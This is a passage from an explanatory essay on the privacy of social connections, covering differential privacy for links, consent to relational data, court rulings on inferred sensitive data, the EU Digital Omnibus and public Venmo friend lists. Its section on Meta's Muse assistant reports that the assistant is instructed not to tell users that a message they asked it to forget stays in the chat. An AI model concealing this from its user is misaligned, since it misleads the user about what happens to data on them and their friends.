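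But PGR has no mathematical guarantee, even for a single link. The replacement graph depends on the real one through the recorded predictions and the pairs the method avoids. Anyone who recovered the replacement graph exactly would know that none of the pairs linked in it are friends. To obtain a link-level guarantee, the researchers combine PGR with one of the six noisy methods. When they use GAP or LPGNet, the replacement graph may contain real links, because checking for them would break the guarantee.

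### Friendships that leave traces in other friendships

The calculation that turned an epsilon of 7 into a probability of 69% assumed that links form independently. But Kifer and Machanavajjhala pointed out in 2011 that one friendship influences which others form later, so hiding a single link may not hide the relationship. If Ana and Ben are friends, they introduce each other to people, and those later friendships remain in the data after the Ana–Ben link is deleted.

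Hehir, Niu and Slavković (2025), in *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*, found that many papers nevertheless describe a link-level guarantee as a limit on what an observer can learn about any one link. They show that this is true if links are independent, and give an extreme example of dependent links, a hive where all the other insects cooperate more if the two queens do. Suppose that 30% of pairs cooperate if the queens do and 20% if they don't. A hive of 1,000 insects then has about 150,000 links in the first case and about 100,000 in the second. Adding noise of about 1 to the number of links satisfies a link-level epsilon of 1, yet anyone who sees the result can tell whether the queens cooperate.

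A milder example is closer to a social network. Suppose Ana has ten other friends, and each is friends with Ben with a probability of 40% if Ana and Ben are friends and 10% if they aren't. The company publishes the graph after random flipping at epsilon 1. An observer who sees the Ana–Ben link can raise the odds that the two are friends by a factor of 2.72. If all ten of Ana's other friends also appear linked to Ben, each of those links raises the odds by a further factor of 1.44, for a combined factor of about 104.

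Hehir and colleagues prove a limit on the effective epsilon in such cases. If the presence of one link can change the probability of the rest of the network by a factor of at most e^α, a link-level guarantee of ε gives that link an effective epsilon of at most ε + α. In the example, ten friendships that are each four times as likely give a factor of 4^10, so α is 13.9 and the limit is 14.9. Random flipping gives a much lower effective epsilon than this because it also randomizes the ten other links.

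The usual reply is that differential privacy is meant to hide only the record of a friendship, not the friendship itself. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) make this precise in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* with a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who are considering whether to answer a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's answer reveals something about Ada's genes, so an observer could learn more about her from the survey than epsilon suggests. The guarantee still limits the effect of changing Ada's own answer, as it did for Dwork's smoker, however the two answers are related.

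The reply is right about the formula, but it is less reassuring for a network. Ada can refuse to answer the survey, but Hehir and colleagues ask who decides whether to report a link between two people, and they find it hard to name a real situation that would produce two networks differing in one link. A person-level guarantee is easier to interpret, because people do decide whether to join a platform. It also covers more of the traces. All ten telltale friendships in the example are Ben's, so a guarantee that hides Ben and all his links hides them too. It would not cover a friendship between two other people who met through Ana and Ben.

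### The Facebook URLs dataset

In February 2020, Facebook and Social Science One, an academic partnership, gave approved researchers data on about 38 million web addresses that people had shared on the platform. For each address, the dataset gives the number of people who viewed, clicked on, shared or reacted to it, broken down by country, month, age group and gender. Facebook added random noise to the counts to satisfy a form of differential privacy.

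Each view or share is a link between a person and a web address, and the basic guarantee protects one such action. The designers set the noise for each kind of action based on how many such actions very active users take. The guarantee therefore covers all of most users' actions, but it is weaker for the few most active users.

Researchers lost most of the detail in small groups. If 30 women in one age group clicked on a local news story and the noise has a standard deviation of 40, the published count could easily be 70 or −10. Totals over many addresses are much more reliable because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

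The noise can also distort statistical analysis. If it has the same variance as the true counts, a simple regression with the published counts as the explanatory variable will, on average, find half of the true effect. Georgina Evans and Gary King developed corrections that give valid estimates with wider margins of error. Even with these corrections, researchers cannot use the dataset to trace how a false story passes from friend to friend, because it contains no friendships.

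## Whose data a connection is: consent, friends and non-users

A company must collect a graph before it can protect it with noise, and it usually gets the graph from users who have agreed to share their contacts or activity. These users also disclose facts about people they know, some of whom never opened an account. One person's privacy therefore depends on what other people disclose. Biczók and Chia introduced the term "interdependent privacy" for this in a 2013 study of Facebook apps that collected data on their users' friends.

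Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, sort privacy dependencies by how an observer learns about one person from others. A dependency is tie-based if the observer learns about Ana through her relationship with Ben. It is similarity-based if the observer infers Ana's traits from those of people she resembles. Guessing someone's religion from their friends' religions uses both. A dependency is difference-based if other people's disclosures reveal how Ana differs from them. For example, if most careful drivers let an insurer track their driving in return for a discount, the insurer may take Ana's refusal as a sign that she drives badly.

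Barocas and Levy divide the tie-based kind further, into four types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Passthrough | Ana tells Ben that she is ill, and Ben tells her employer |
| Bycatch | A company collects Ben's photos, and Ana is in some of them |
| Identification | Police trace Ana through the DNA of a relative |
| Tie-justified observation | An intelligence agency monitors Ana because she phones a suspect |

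Ana can ask Ben to keep a secret, but she can't ask every careful driver to turn down a discount. Barocas and Levy argue that different kinds of privacy dependency raise different moral concerns and need different laws. American privacy law mostly focuses on the individual. A review of their article in the legal journal Jotwell points out that consumer genetics companies ask one person for authorisation before processing a genetic profile, though relatives share much of it.

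### Is each user's permission enough?

Platforms usually justify collecting relational data by pointing to their users' consent. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People have the right to decide who gets information about them.
2. Ana's friend list, messages and contacts are information about Ana.
3. Ana may therefore give them to a platform.
4. Ben has the same right over his own list.
5. So if the platform takes data only from people who agree, it takes nobody's information without permission.

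This argument fails for the link between Ana and Ben. The second step is true but leaves out that the link is also information about Ben. The fourth gives Ben a right to refuse that achieves little, because if he doesn't share his list, the platform gets the same link from Ana's. Suppose 20% of users agree to share their lists, independently of one another. The platform misses a link only if both people refuse, so it obtains 36% of all links. Someone who has never joined is worse off. If 100 people have her phone number and each has a 5% chance of uploading their contacts, again independently, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one upload contains it.

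People need to be able to describe their own lives. If Ben could veto every record that mentions him, Ana could not name him as her emergency contact, and someone leaving an abusive partner could not export that partner's messages as evidence. These examples support Ana's right to use her link to Ben for her own purposes, but they don't show that she can license a company to use it for advertising or for guessing Ben's traits. A defender of consent could argue that Ben chose to befriend Ana and took the risk that she would talk about it. But Ben gave Ana his number so that she could call him, which doesn't mean he agreed to a company using it.

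A middle position would let Ana's permission cover what the company does for her, such as backing up her contacts, and require Ben's permission for anything else. This is harder to administer than a single tick box because the company has to separate the two kinds of use.

### What one app collected from its users' friends

In the Cambridge Analytica case, most of the people whose data was collected had not agreed to it. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz that Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, ran on Facebook. At the time, an app with one user's permission could also read data about that user's friends, unless the friends had changed a separate setting. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people, or about 320 for each person who installed the app.

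The US Federal Trade Commission responded in July 2019 with a $5 billion penalty against Facebook. The commission alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. The settlement also required Facebook to supervise outside apps more closely and create an independent privacy committee on its board. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too weak.

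In a separate decision that December, the FTC ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived people who installed the app by falsely promising that it would not collect their names or other identifying details. Their friends, who made up nearly all the people affected, had received no promise from the app. A rule against deception protects those friends only indirectly, through what the platform has told them about its settings.

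Facebook helped friends more directly in 2014, when it announced that apps would see only those of a user's friends who had also installed the app, in effect requiring both people's permission. Existing apps had a year to adapt, and the FTC alleged that some favoured developers kept their access to friends' data for years longer. The new rule limited only outsiders, since Facebook still held the whole graph.

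### Uploading an address book

An address book can show a platform a user's connections to people who have never seen its terms. Scientific American's *Social Media Sites Can Profile Your Contacts* traces concern about shadow profiles, the information companies hold about people who didn't provide it, to an advocacy group's accusation against Facebook in 2011. Ireland's data protection commissioner then audited Facebook and found that it received data it could have used to build such profiles, but found no sign that it had.

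A bug in 2013 gave firmer evidence for people with accounts. Facebook had stored some phone numbers and email addresses from other people's uploads alongside users' accounts. When users downloaded their own data, some received contact details that their friends had never given to Facebook. The bug affected about six million people.

European courts and regulators have since ruled on several parts of the practice. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case about Friend Finder, a Facebook feature that searched users' email contacts and sent invitations to those who weren't members. Facebook argued that its users had sent the invitations. The court held that the invitations were Facebook's own advertising, and that emailing them to people who had not agreed to it was unlawful harassment. It also held that Facebook had misled its users, because the explanation that it would search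 their whole address book was behind a link about whether it stored their passwords.

The Belgian data protection authority ruled more directly on consent in 2020, when it fined the social network Twoo €50,000 over its "invite a friend" feature. It held that users could not consent on their contacts' behalf. But it accepted that a platform might briefly compare an address book with its membership list to find a user's friends, as long as it then deleted everyone else's details. This is close to the middle position, since the platform may use the contacts for the person who uploaded them but may not keep the rest for itself.

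WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, wanted to quickly add a user's contacts to the user's list when they later joined. It therefore turned each non-user's number into a shortened code, deleted the number, and stored the code with the accounts of the users who had uploaded the number. The company argued that the code identified nobody because at least 16 different numbers could produce it.

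WhatsApp argued that the codes it made from non-users' phone numbers were not personal data, because each code matched 16 possible numbers. Ireland's regulator accepted this in its draft decision, but the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national regulators, overruled it in 2021. WhatsApp's argument is weakened by the links it stored between each code and the users who had uploaded the number. If Ana, Ben and Chloe are all linked to the same code, the number probably belongs to someone all three know, which may leave only one of the 16 candidates. The final decision fined WhatsApp €225 million for telling both users and non-users too little about how it used their data.

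WhatsApp challenged the board's ruling. The EU's General Court refused to hear the case in 2022, but in February 2026 the Court of Justice held that the challenge was admissible and sent the case back to the General Court. The Court of Justice did not decide whether WhatsApp had treated non-users lawfully.

### Assistants that keep notes on friends

An AI assistant with access to someone's messages can record far more about the people they know than an uploaded address book, which contains little more than names and numbers. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can connect to its users' email and apps. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the instructions that control it. Every hour, Muse updates pages on its user and on the people, including non-users, who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages cover how the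 user met each person, the interests they share, their disputes, and "tensions and alliances" in the group. Muse had about four million users when the article appeared, a month after the launch.

Meta did not dispute the findings. A spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share" to be a helpful assistant. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of a dinner party, where the assistant recalls the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations. A dietary restriction can indicate a religion or an illness, although most people would welcome a friend remembering theirs when cooking for them.

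Meta's strongest defence is that these pages resemble a diary, since people have always written notes about their friends without asking them. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Meta states that other people's assistants cannot reach this machine and that Meta's advertising systems do not receive the data. If so, two users who both know Ana have separate pages about her, and nobody combines them into one profile. Meta also planned to offer encryption later in the year that would prevent the company itself from reading the data.

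The comparison with a diary is imperfect because a diarist writes down what seems worth keeping, whereas Muse processes everything it can read. The separation also has exceptions. Assistants remove identifying details and pass on general lessons, such as when a reminder works best. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta may use people's queries unless they opt out.

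Only the user has any controls. Ben can limit what Muse reads, look through its files or tell it to forget something. But TIME found that the original message may stay in the chat and that Muse has instructions not to mention this. Ana may not know that his assistant has a page about her, and she has no way to correct it. Encryption would keep Meta from reading the page, but Ana still might not know about it and couldn't correct it.

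Muse's pages are private, so outsiders can't check how much such an assistant gets right about a user's friends. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a similar process. The researchers paid 465 people in the United States to install Priva-See, an app that asked for access to their contacts, calendar, location and photos. Two open models from 2024 then used that data, including at most ten photos, to produce five inferences about each participant. The participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate.

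Many inferences concerned other people. An inference could have more than one subject:

| Subject of the inference | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| The participant | 70.3% |
| The participant or someone close to them | 23.9% |
| Family or a relationship | 9.6% |
| A child | 2.2% |
| Someone else | 0.8% |

One inference, which the participant rated as accurate, was that they or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. About 2.3% of inferences named a participant, friend or relative. The contact list helped here because people often use the "organisation" field to note how they know someone, for instance by entering the name of a dating app.

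The study provides less evidence of how accurate the inferences about friends were. Radway and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for each subject, and only the participants, not their friends, rated the results. A guess about "you or someone close to you" is also easy to get right. Some wrong guesses still exposed another person. The app suggested that one participant might own or often ride a horse, but the photos showed the participant's daughter standing next to the horse.

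Participants had to share at least 30 contacts each, so 465 permissions covered about 14,000 entries. One participant objected on a contact's behalf to an inference about links to addiction recovery, because people in recovery might not want others to know. Afterwards, 52% of participants said they would change how they grant permissions, though comfort with sharing contacts, which had started lowest, fell least. The researchers recommend that, before users agree, phones warn them what an app could infer. This would help a considerate user protect friends, but the user would still make the decision.

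### Utah's two answers

A law that lets people take their connections to another platform has to settle whose connections they are. Utah has given two answers in two years. The Utah Code's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) requires social media companies to let users move their personal data between services, and it counts a user's "social graph" as personal data. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) rewrote the definition before most of the act had taken effect:

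| | In force since 1 July 2026 | From 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's connections with other users | Part of her graph | Part of her graph |
| Other people's responses to her posts | Part of her graph, unless they made them private | Not part of her graph |
| What she can move | A common set of data | A common set or a part she selects |
| Other users' consent | A general rule that a user's data moves only with that user's consent | The same rule, applied expressly to data that would move in somebody else's graph |

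Suppose Ben writes a public comment under Ana's photo, and Ana then moves to a new service. Under the current text, the comment is part of her graph, which suggests that her consent is enough, though Ben could argue that the comment is his personal data too. Under the 2027 text, the comment is no longer part of her graph, and the company has to give Ben a chance to consent before transferring his data with her graph.

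The new version still leaves gaps. The act defines a "user" as someone in Utah, so the consent rule does not protect Ben if he lives in Nevada. The rule covers transfers through the interface that companies must build between their services. A separate provision lets Ana request a portable copy of her data, including her social graph, and does not mention other people's consent. From 2027 the company must give her that copy within five business days, and she could then upload it elsewhere. The act also gives Ben no right to see what a company has inferred about him, since companies need not hand over inferences.

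Stronger protection for Ben makes the law less useful to Ana. One purpose of the act is to stop companies from keeping users by making it hard to leave. If Ana has 144 friends and 30% of them respond to a consent request, she can take about 43 connections to the new service. The large platform she is leaving keeps all 144, and can present her loss as respect for her friends' privacy. She would lose fewer connections if the company asked every user once, in advance, whether their friends may take the connection with them. The 2027 text seems to allow this, because it requires a lasting method of giving consent.

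### When other people's sales lower the price

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2022) argues that even an informed and careful user may share too much when privacy is interdependent. Once other people have revealed most of the information about a user, she gains little by withholding her own data, so she will sell it cheaply.

Suppose Ana and Ben would each lose $10 if a platform knew everything about them. Their data is related, so each one's data also reveals something about the other:

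| Who sells | What the platform learns about Ana | Ana's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | $0 |
| Only Ben | 30% | $3 |
| Only Ana | 50% | $5 |
| Both | 60% | $6 |

If Ben sells his data, Ana loses $3 even if she keeps hers. Selling her own data costs her another $3, so she will accept any price above that, and Ben reasons the same way. The platform pays them about $6 in total for data whose sale costs them $12. If complete knowledge of one person is worth $8 to the platform, it gains $9.60 and profits by $3.60, while the three parties together are $2.40 worse off.

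Ana and Ben would be better off if they both refused. But the platform can offer Ben $5, which covers his loss even if Ana refuses, then offer Ana $3 and still make $1.60. The low prices therefore don't show that people care little about privacy. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem in the model either, because having rival buyers doesn't stop one person's data from revealing another's.

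The model shows what can happen, not how often it does. If complete knowledge were worth $11 to the platform, the sale would produce a net gain of $1.20, although Ana and Ben would still get only half of what they lost. The example also counts everything the platform learns as a loss, though many people like some of the results, such as useful friend suggestions. The economists suggest an intermediary that removes from each person's data whatever it reveals about people who haven't agreed to share. This is hardly possible for a friend list, since every entry is about someone else.

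Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that companies collect data largely because of what it shows about other people, so giving each individual more control leaves much of the harm unaddressed. In her account, the wrong lies in the unequal social relations that data use creates or deepens. She proposes moving from individual data rights towards democratic institutions that decide what data people may collect and for what purpose.

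Her proposal can separate cases that individual consent treats alike. A health agency might use records of who met whom to trace an outbreak, while an insurer might use the same records to raise the premiums of people whose friends are ill. Under individual consent, each project goes ahead if enough people agree. A public body could permit the first and forbid the second, and it could consider the interests of the friends, who had not consented. It could also approve useful projects that would fail if every person in the records had a veto.

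But a majority can vote to expose a minority. A town might vote to give the police a map of everyone's contacts, and the people with most to fear from that map may be too few to stop it. Individual rights would then still be needed as a minimum that no vote could remove, which brings back the question of whether Ana or Ben controls their link. There is also no obvious electorate, because friendships cross town and national borders. And some of those affected cannot organise. The psychiatrist's patients whom Facebook suggested to one another had a common interest in stopping the suggestions, but they could not have met to discuss it without revealing that they were patients.

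## What data protection law covers when facts are inferred

Data protection law already gives individuals some rights that no vote can remove. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, lets people see, correct and erase their personal data, and requires every organisation that uses it to have a legal basis. But the GDPR never mentions graphs, so the protection it gives depends on how courts and regulators classify links, networks without names, inferences and trained models.

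### Links and guesses

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A link between Ana and Ben relates to both of them, so both have rights over it.

A guess about a person also counts as personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the term can cover opinions and assessments. EU regulators had written in 2007 that information need not be true to be personal data. A platform that stores "probably Catholic" next to Ben's name therefore holds personal data about him, even if he is a Methodist or has no account.

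The general pattern behind the guess, such as the rate at which friends share a religion, is not personal data, because it does not relate to a particular person. To that extent, the law is consistent with Bun and colleagues' argument that statistical inference is not a privacy violation. But applying the rate to Ben creates new information about him, and the GDPR covers that step.

### Networks with the names removed

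Under the GDPR, replacing names with numbers is pseudonymisation if someone keeps the list matching numbers to names. The leading case on such data began when the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments on whether they should receive compensation. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could reverse. It then sent the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte without having told the people who wrote them that it would.

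In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for every recipient. This depends on whether the recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify people, including cross-checking against other information. But the agency could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, so it still had to tell them who would receive the comments, as the law firm De Bandt explains. The case arose under the rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines these terms identically.

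Cross-checking is how re-identification works in a graph, so the status of a network without names depends heavily on who holds it:

| Holder | What the holder can compare it with | Personal data for the holder? |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Its own list of names and numbers | Yes |
| A company with a named graph of many of the same people | That graph | Almost certainly |
| A contractor with no other data | Whatever its staff know | Perhaps not |

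Even the contractor's position is doubtful. Deloitte's staff were unlikely to recognise a stranger's comment about a bank, but a contractor's staff may have accounts on the network whose graph they receive. Backstrom and colleagues showed that a few friends can often find themselves in an anonymous graph and then identify the people around them.

Whether data is personal can also change with time. Under the Court's earlier rulings, a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Agents like the one Lermen and colleagues tested have greatly reduced that effort. A dataset that was not personal for its recipient five years ago may therefore be personal now, even if nobody has changed it.

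### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. If an organisation had no means reasonably likely to identify a person, information about that person would not be personal data for that organisation. If it passed the information to someone who did have such means, the information would become personal data only for the recipient.

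Suppose a platform gives a research firm a graph that labels users only by number, and the firm cannot identify any of them. The firm then sells the graph to an advertiser that has a graph of the same people with their names. Under the Commission's wording, the GDPR would apply to the advertiser but not to the research firm.

The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they argued that the definition should state what personal data is, not what it isn't. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed both provisions from its draft in February 2026. D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 countries, protested that the removal would undermine the package's purpose.

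The Council worked instead on a separate article about pseudonymisation. According to its June draft, published as *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), data can become personal for both the sender and the recipient when it reaches someone able to identify people. The research firm in the example would then be responsible too. A September version added that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*.

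The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it keeps the existing definition. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the definition as relative and backed by a new article. Both can be right, because the general definition stays the same while the new article governs who counts as able to identify someone. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the definition is unchanged only on the surface.

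Critics on the other side think the Council did too little. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the Council's approach gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.

None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations can't start before then. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading the Parliament's work, opposes changing the definition of personal data, according to Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). Until the two sides agree, the existing definition applies as the Court interpreted it in 2025.

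### When a friend list counts as sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, and of data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent or has clearly made the data public.

The Court of Justice extended this protection to inferred facts in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuania required the heads of organisations receiving public money to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's partner. The director of an environmental organisation refused to file one. The Court held that publishing a partner's name can indirectly reveal the declarant's sexual orientation and therefore falls under Article 9. Pinsent Masons,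 a law firm, explains that this covers any data from which someone can work out a sensitive fact by comparison or deduction. The reasoning applies whether the partner is of the same or the opposite sex, and it also protects the partner, who may never have declared anything.

A year later, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court applied similar reasoning to Facebook's practice of collecting data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts. The Court held that Article 9 applies if this allows a sensitive fact to be revealed about a user or anyone else, even if the fact is incorrect or the company was not trying to learn it. If a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

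Together, the rulings appear to cover many friend lists. A platform that holds Ana's list also knows what her friends have disclosed, so it can infer her religion even if it never tries to. The phrase "anyone else" also covers non-users whose friends are members. They have not consented, and the platform may have no way to ask them.

The problem with this reading is that it would cover too much other data. A partner's name is almost enough on its own to infer the trait, but a single friend reveals very little. In the earlier Bayes example, a person was less likely than average to have the trait if only one of their ten friends had it. If all data that shifted such an estimate counted as sensitive, surnames and postcodes would too, and a social network might need explicit consent from everyone in its graph.

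The Court has not said how probable an inference must be. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it held that online orders for medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying them for someone else, so the inference need not be certain. A workable rule would treat a list as sensitive only when it makes a sensitive trait likely, given what the holder knows about the people on it. But a platform would have to make the inference about every user to find out who has such a list.

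Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought a case against Meta. An analysis he had commissioned of his Facebook friend list concluded that he was gay and had done his civilian service with the Red Cross in Salzburg. In its 2024 judgment (C-446/21), the Court held that Schrems's public mention of his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to use other data about it for personalised advertising. It did not decide whether the friend list itself was sensitive.

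The law is clearer about public friend lists. In the Lithuanian case, the ethics commission argued that it lacked the resources to check every declaration. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the Court held that this did not justify publication and that showing the information to a limited audience would have been enough. The GDPR also bars default settings that expose personal data to an unlimited number of people without any action by the person concerned. A friend list that is public by default, as Facebook's was in 2012, is hard to reconcile with either the ruling or the GDPR.

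### When a model counts as anonymous

If a trained model contains no personal data, people have no right to see or erase anything in it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data about the people in its training data, from the model itself or by querying it. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain that data. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they also look at whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer facts about them.

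Hamburg's regulator had taken a different view a few months earlier. IAPP reports that it concluded that large language models do not store personal data, so people's rights do not apply to the model itself. Even if this holds for language models, it does not fit many graph neural networks (GNNs). LinkedIn's system, for example, computes a list of numbers for each member, and that list is personal data. The Board also considers that a model designed to provide information about the people in its training data cannot be anonymous, and a model that suggests friends to existing users is designed to do this.

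The known attacks matter more for GNNs that learn a general rule and apply it to new people. The Board expects companies to test their models against attacks such as membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction. Its list does not name link stealing, but a friendship revealed by that attack is personal data about both people.

An average result is not enough for such a test, because the GDPR protects each individual. Lassila and colleagues' attack found few members of larger training graphs, but LinkTeller found nearly all the links of some Twitch users who had only a few. A company that reported only an average could describe its model as anonymous while the users with the fewest connections were exposed.

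A successful attack also does not prove that a model contains a particular link. D'Angelo and colleagues showed this with a test on deleted citations. If someone can infer a friendship from a model only because similar people tend to be friends, the information did not come from a record of that friendship, and its legal status is unclear.

The Board's opinion leaves out specially protected data and profiling, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes. The Digital Omnibus would add an exception to Article 9 for AI training. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), limits the exception to sensitive data that a developer processes incidentally and did not intend to use. A social graph is a poor match for this exception, because the links that reveal a shared religion are often the ones that make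 the model accurate.

### Inferences in US state law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws vary. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to see these inferences, even when the business drew them from public records, though the business need not reveal trade secrets. Since 2025 the act has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it.

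The act's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, so it can keep a guess about Ben based on his friends' profiles even if he asks for its deletion. He also cannot demand information about himself that belongs to someone else, or that the business keeps on someone else's behalf. Ana's uploaded address book and the pages about friends that Meta's assistant Muse keeps for its users probably fall into this category.

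Some other states have rules of their own:

| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Companies need consent to infer religion, health, sexual orientation and certain other traits, with a narrow exception for inferences they delete within 24 hours |
| Connecticut | Since July 2026, people have had the right to see inferences that a company has drawn from their data |
| Washington | The state's health privacy law covers health facts inferred from other data, and people can sue |

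Colorado comes closest to the EU, but its rule applies only when a company makes the inference, while the EU rulings apply when the data makes the inference possible. A rule like Colorado's would probably not cover the psychiatrist's patients whom Facebook suggested to one another, because as far as anyone knows Facebook drew no medical conclusion and the patients worked it out themselves. Under the EU rulings, the patients could argue that the suggestions revealed information about their health.

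### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that even EU law gives people too little control over what others conclude about them. They point to a 2014 case in which the Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of an immigration application was not itself personal data. Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

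- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and reliable.

People could then challenge inferences that they considered unreasonable.

Suppose an employer infers sexual orientation from friend lists. With the error rates assumed earlier for the MIT students' program, most of the men flagged would not be gay, so the method would fail the reliability test. A more cautious program might pass that test but could still fail the other two. The employer would also have to justify the inferences before making them, so a man wrongly identified as gay would not have to disclose his orientation to object.

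A practical objection to a duty to prove reliability is that it could encourage companies to collect more sensitive data. A company cannot measure how reliably it infers a hidden trait without knowing the trait for some people, a problem the MIT students also had. Companies could test on volunteers instead, but people who volunteer that information may have different friends from people who hide it.

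Companies also object that explaining their methods would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. EU law partly addresses this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy over an automated decision must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Choosing who should decide which inferences are "acceptable" is harder, because people disagree about that and companies would write the first justification themselves. In the United States, such a right might also conflict with freedom of speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of data on doctors' prescriptions for marketing.

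The proposal is also less necessary for sensitive traits than it was in 2019, because the Court has since brought many inferences about them under Article 9. It would add more protection against inferences about matters Article 9 does not list, such as whether someone is lonely, in debt or about to resign.

Minnesota has enacted a narrower version. Since July 2025, people profiled by a company for an important decision, such as a loan or a job, have been able to question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data about themselves that the company used. If that data is wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. But when the profile is based on data about a person's friends, the mistake may be in that data, which the person has no right to review.

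## Limits on who may see and use a map of connections

Rights under data protection law depend on whether a friend list or an inference counts as personal or sensitive data. Rules on what strangers see by default, how much one account can look up, and what a government may buy apply regardless of that classification.

### Friend lists that are public by default

In 2021 BuzzFeed News reporters found President Joe Biden's account on Venmo, a US payment app, in less than ten minutes, using only the app's search function and its public friend lists (*We Found Joe Biden's Secret Venmo*). Biden had fewer than ten friends and had kept his payments private, but one friend's account appeared to be his wife's, and that account led to those of aides and relatives. Venmo had no setting to hide a friend list, and many lists had filled up from users' phone contacts or Facebook friends.

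Former Venmo employees told the reporters that the lists were part of the original design, because people more readily trust a stranger's account if it is connected to their social circle. The lists also showed which journalists knew Trump administration officials. Therapists who took payment through Venmo had not realised that their lists revealed whom they were treating.

Venmo then added two settings for friend lists, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had complained about the lists since early 2019. One hides a user's own list. The other removes the user from their friends' lists, which the user cannot otherwise control. Friend lists stayed public by default.

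The default matters more than either setting. Suppose that 10% of users, independently of one another, change whatever they are given:

| Design | Share of links hidden from strangers |
|---|---|
| Public by default, and users can hide their own list | 1% |
| Public by default, and users can also leave their friends' lists | 19% |
| Private by default, and users can open their own list | 81% |

In the first design a link disappears only if both people act, while in the second either person can remove it by using both settings.

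Later reporting suggests that many people never touched the settings. Fortune (2024) reported that the Venmo friend list of JD Vance, then a candidate for vice president, showed his ties to technology executives and to the institution behind the conservative plan Project 2025. In 2025 WIRED found a list of 328 people under the name of Mike Waltz, the national security adviser. Gizmodo's *Trump's National Security Advisor Left His Venmo Friends Public* notes that his payments did not seem to be public, and that the list included journalists and many private individuals. NOTUS reporters started from one former congressman's 234 friends and found that all but one of the former lawmakers among them also had public lists. Journalists chose these people because of their jobs, so the cases don't show how many ordinary users are exposed.

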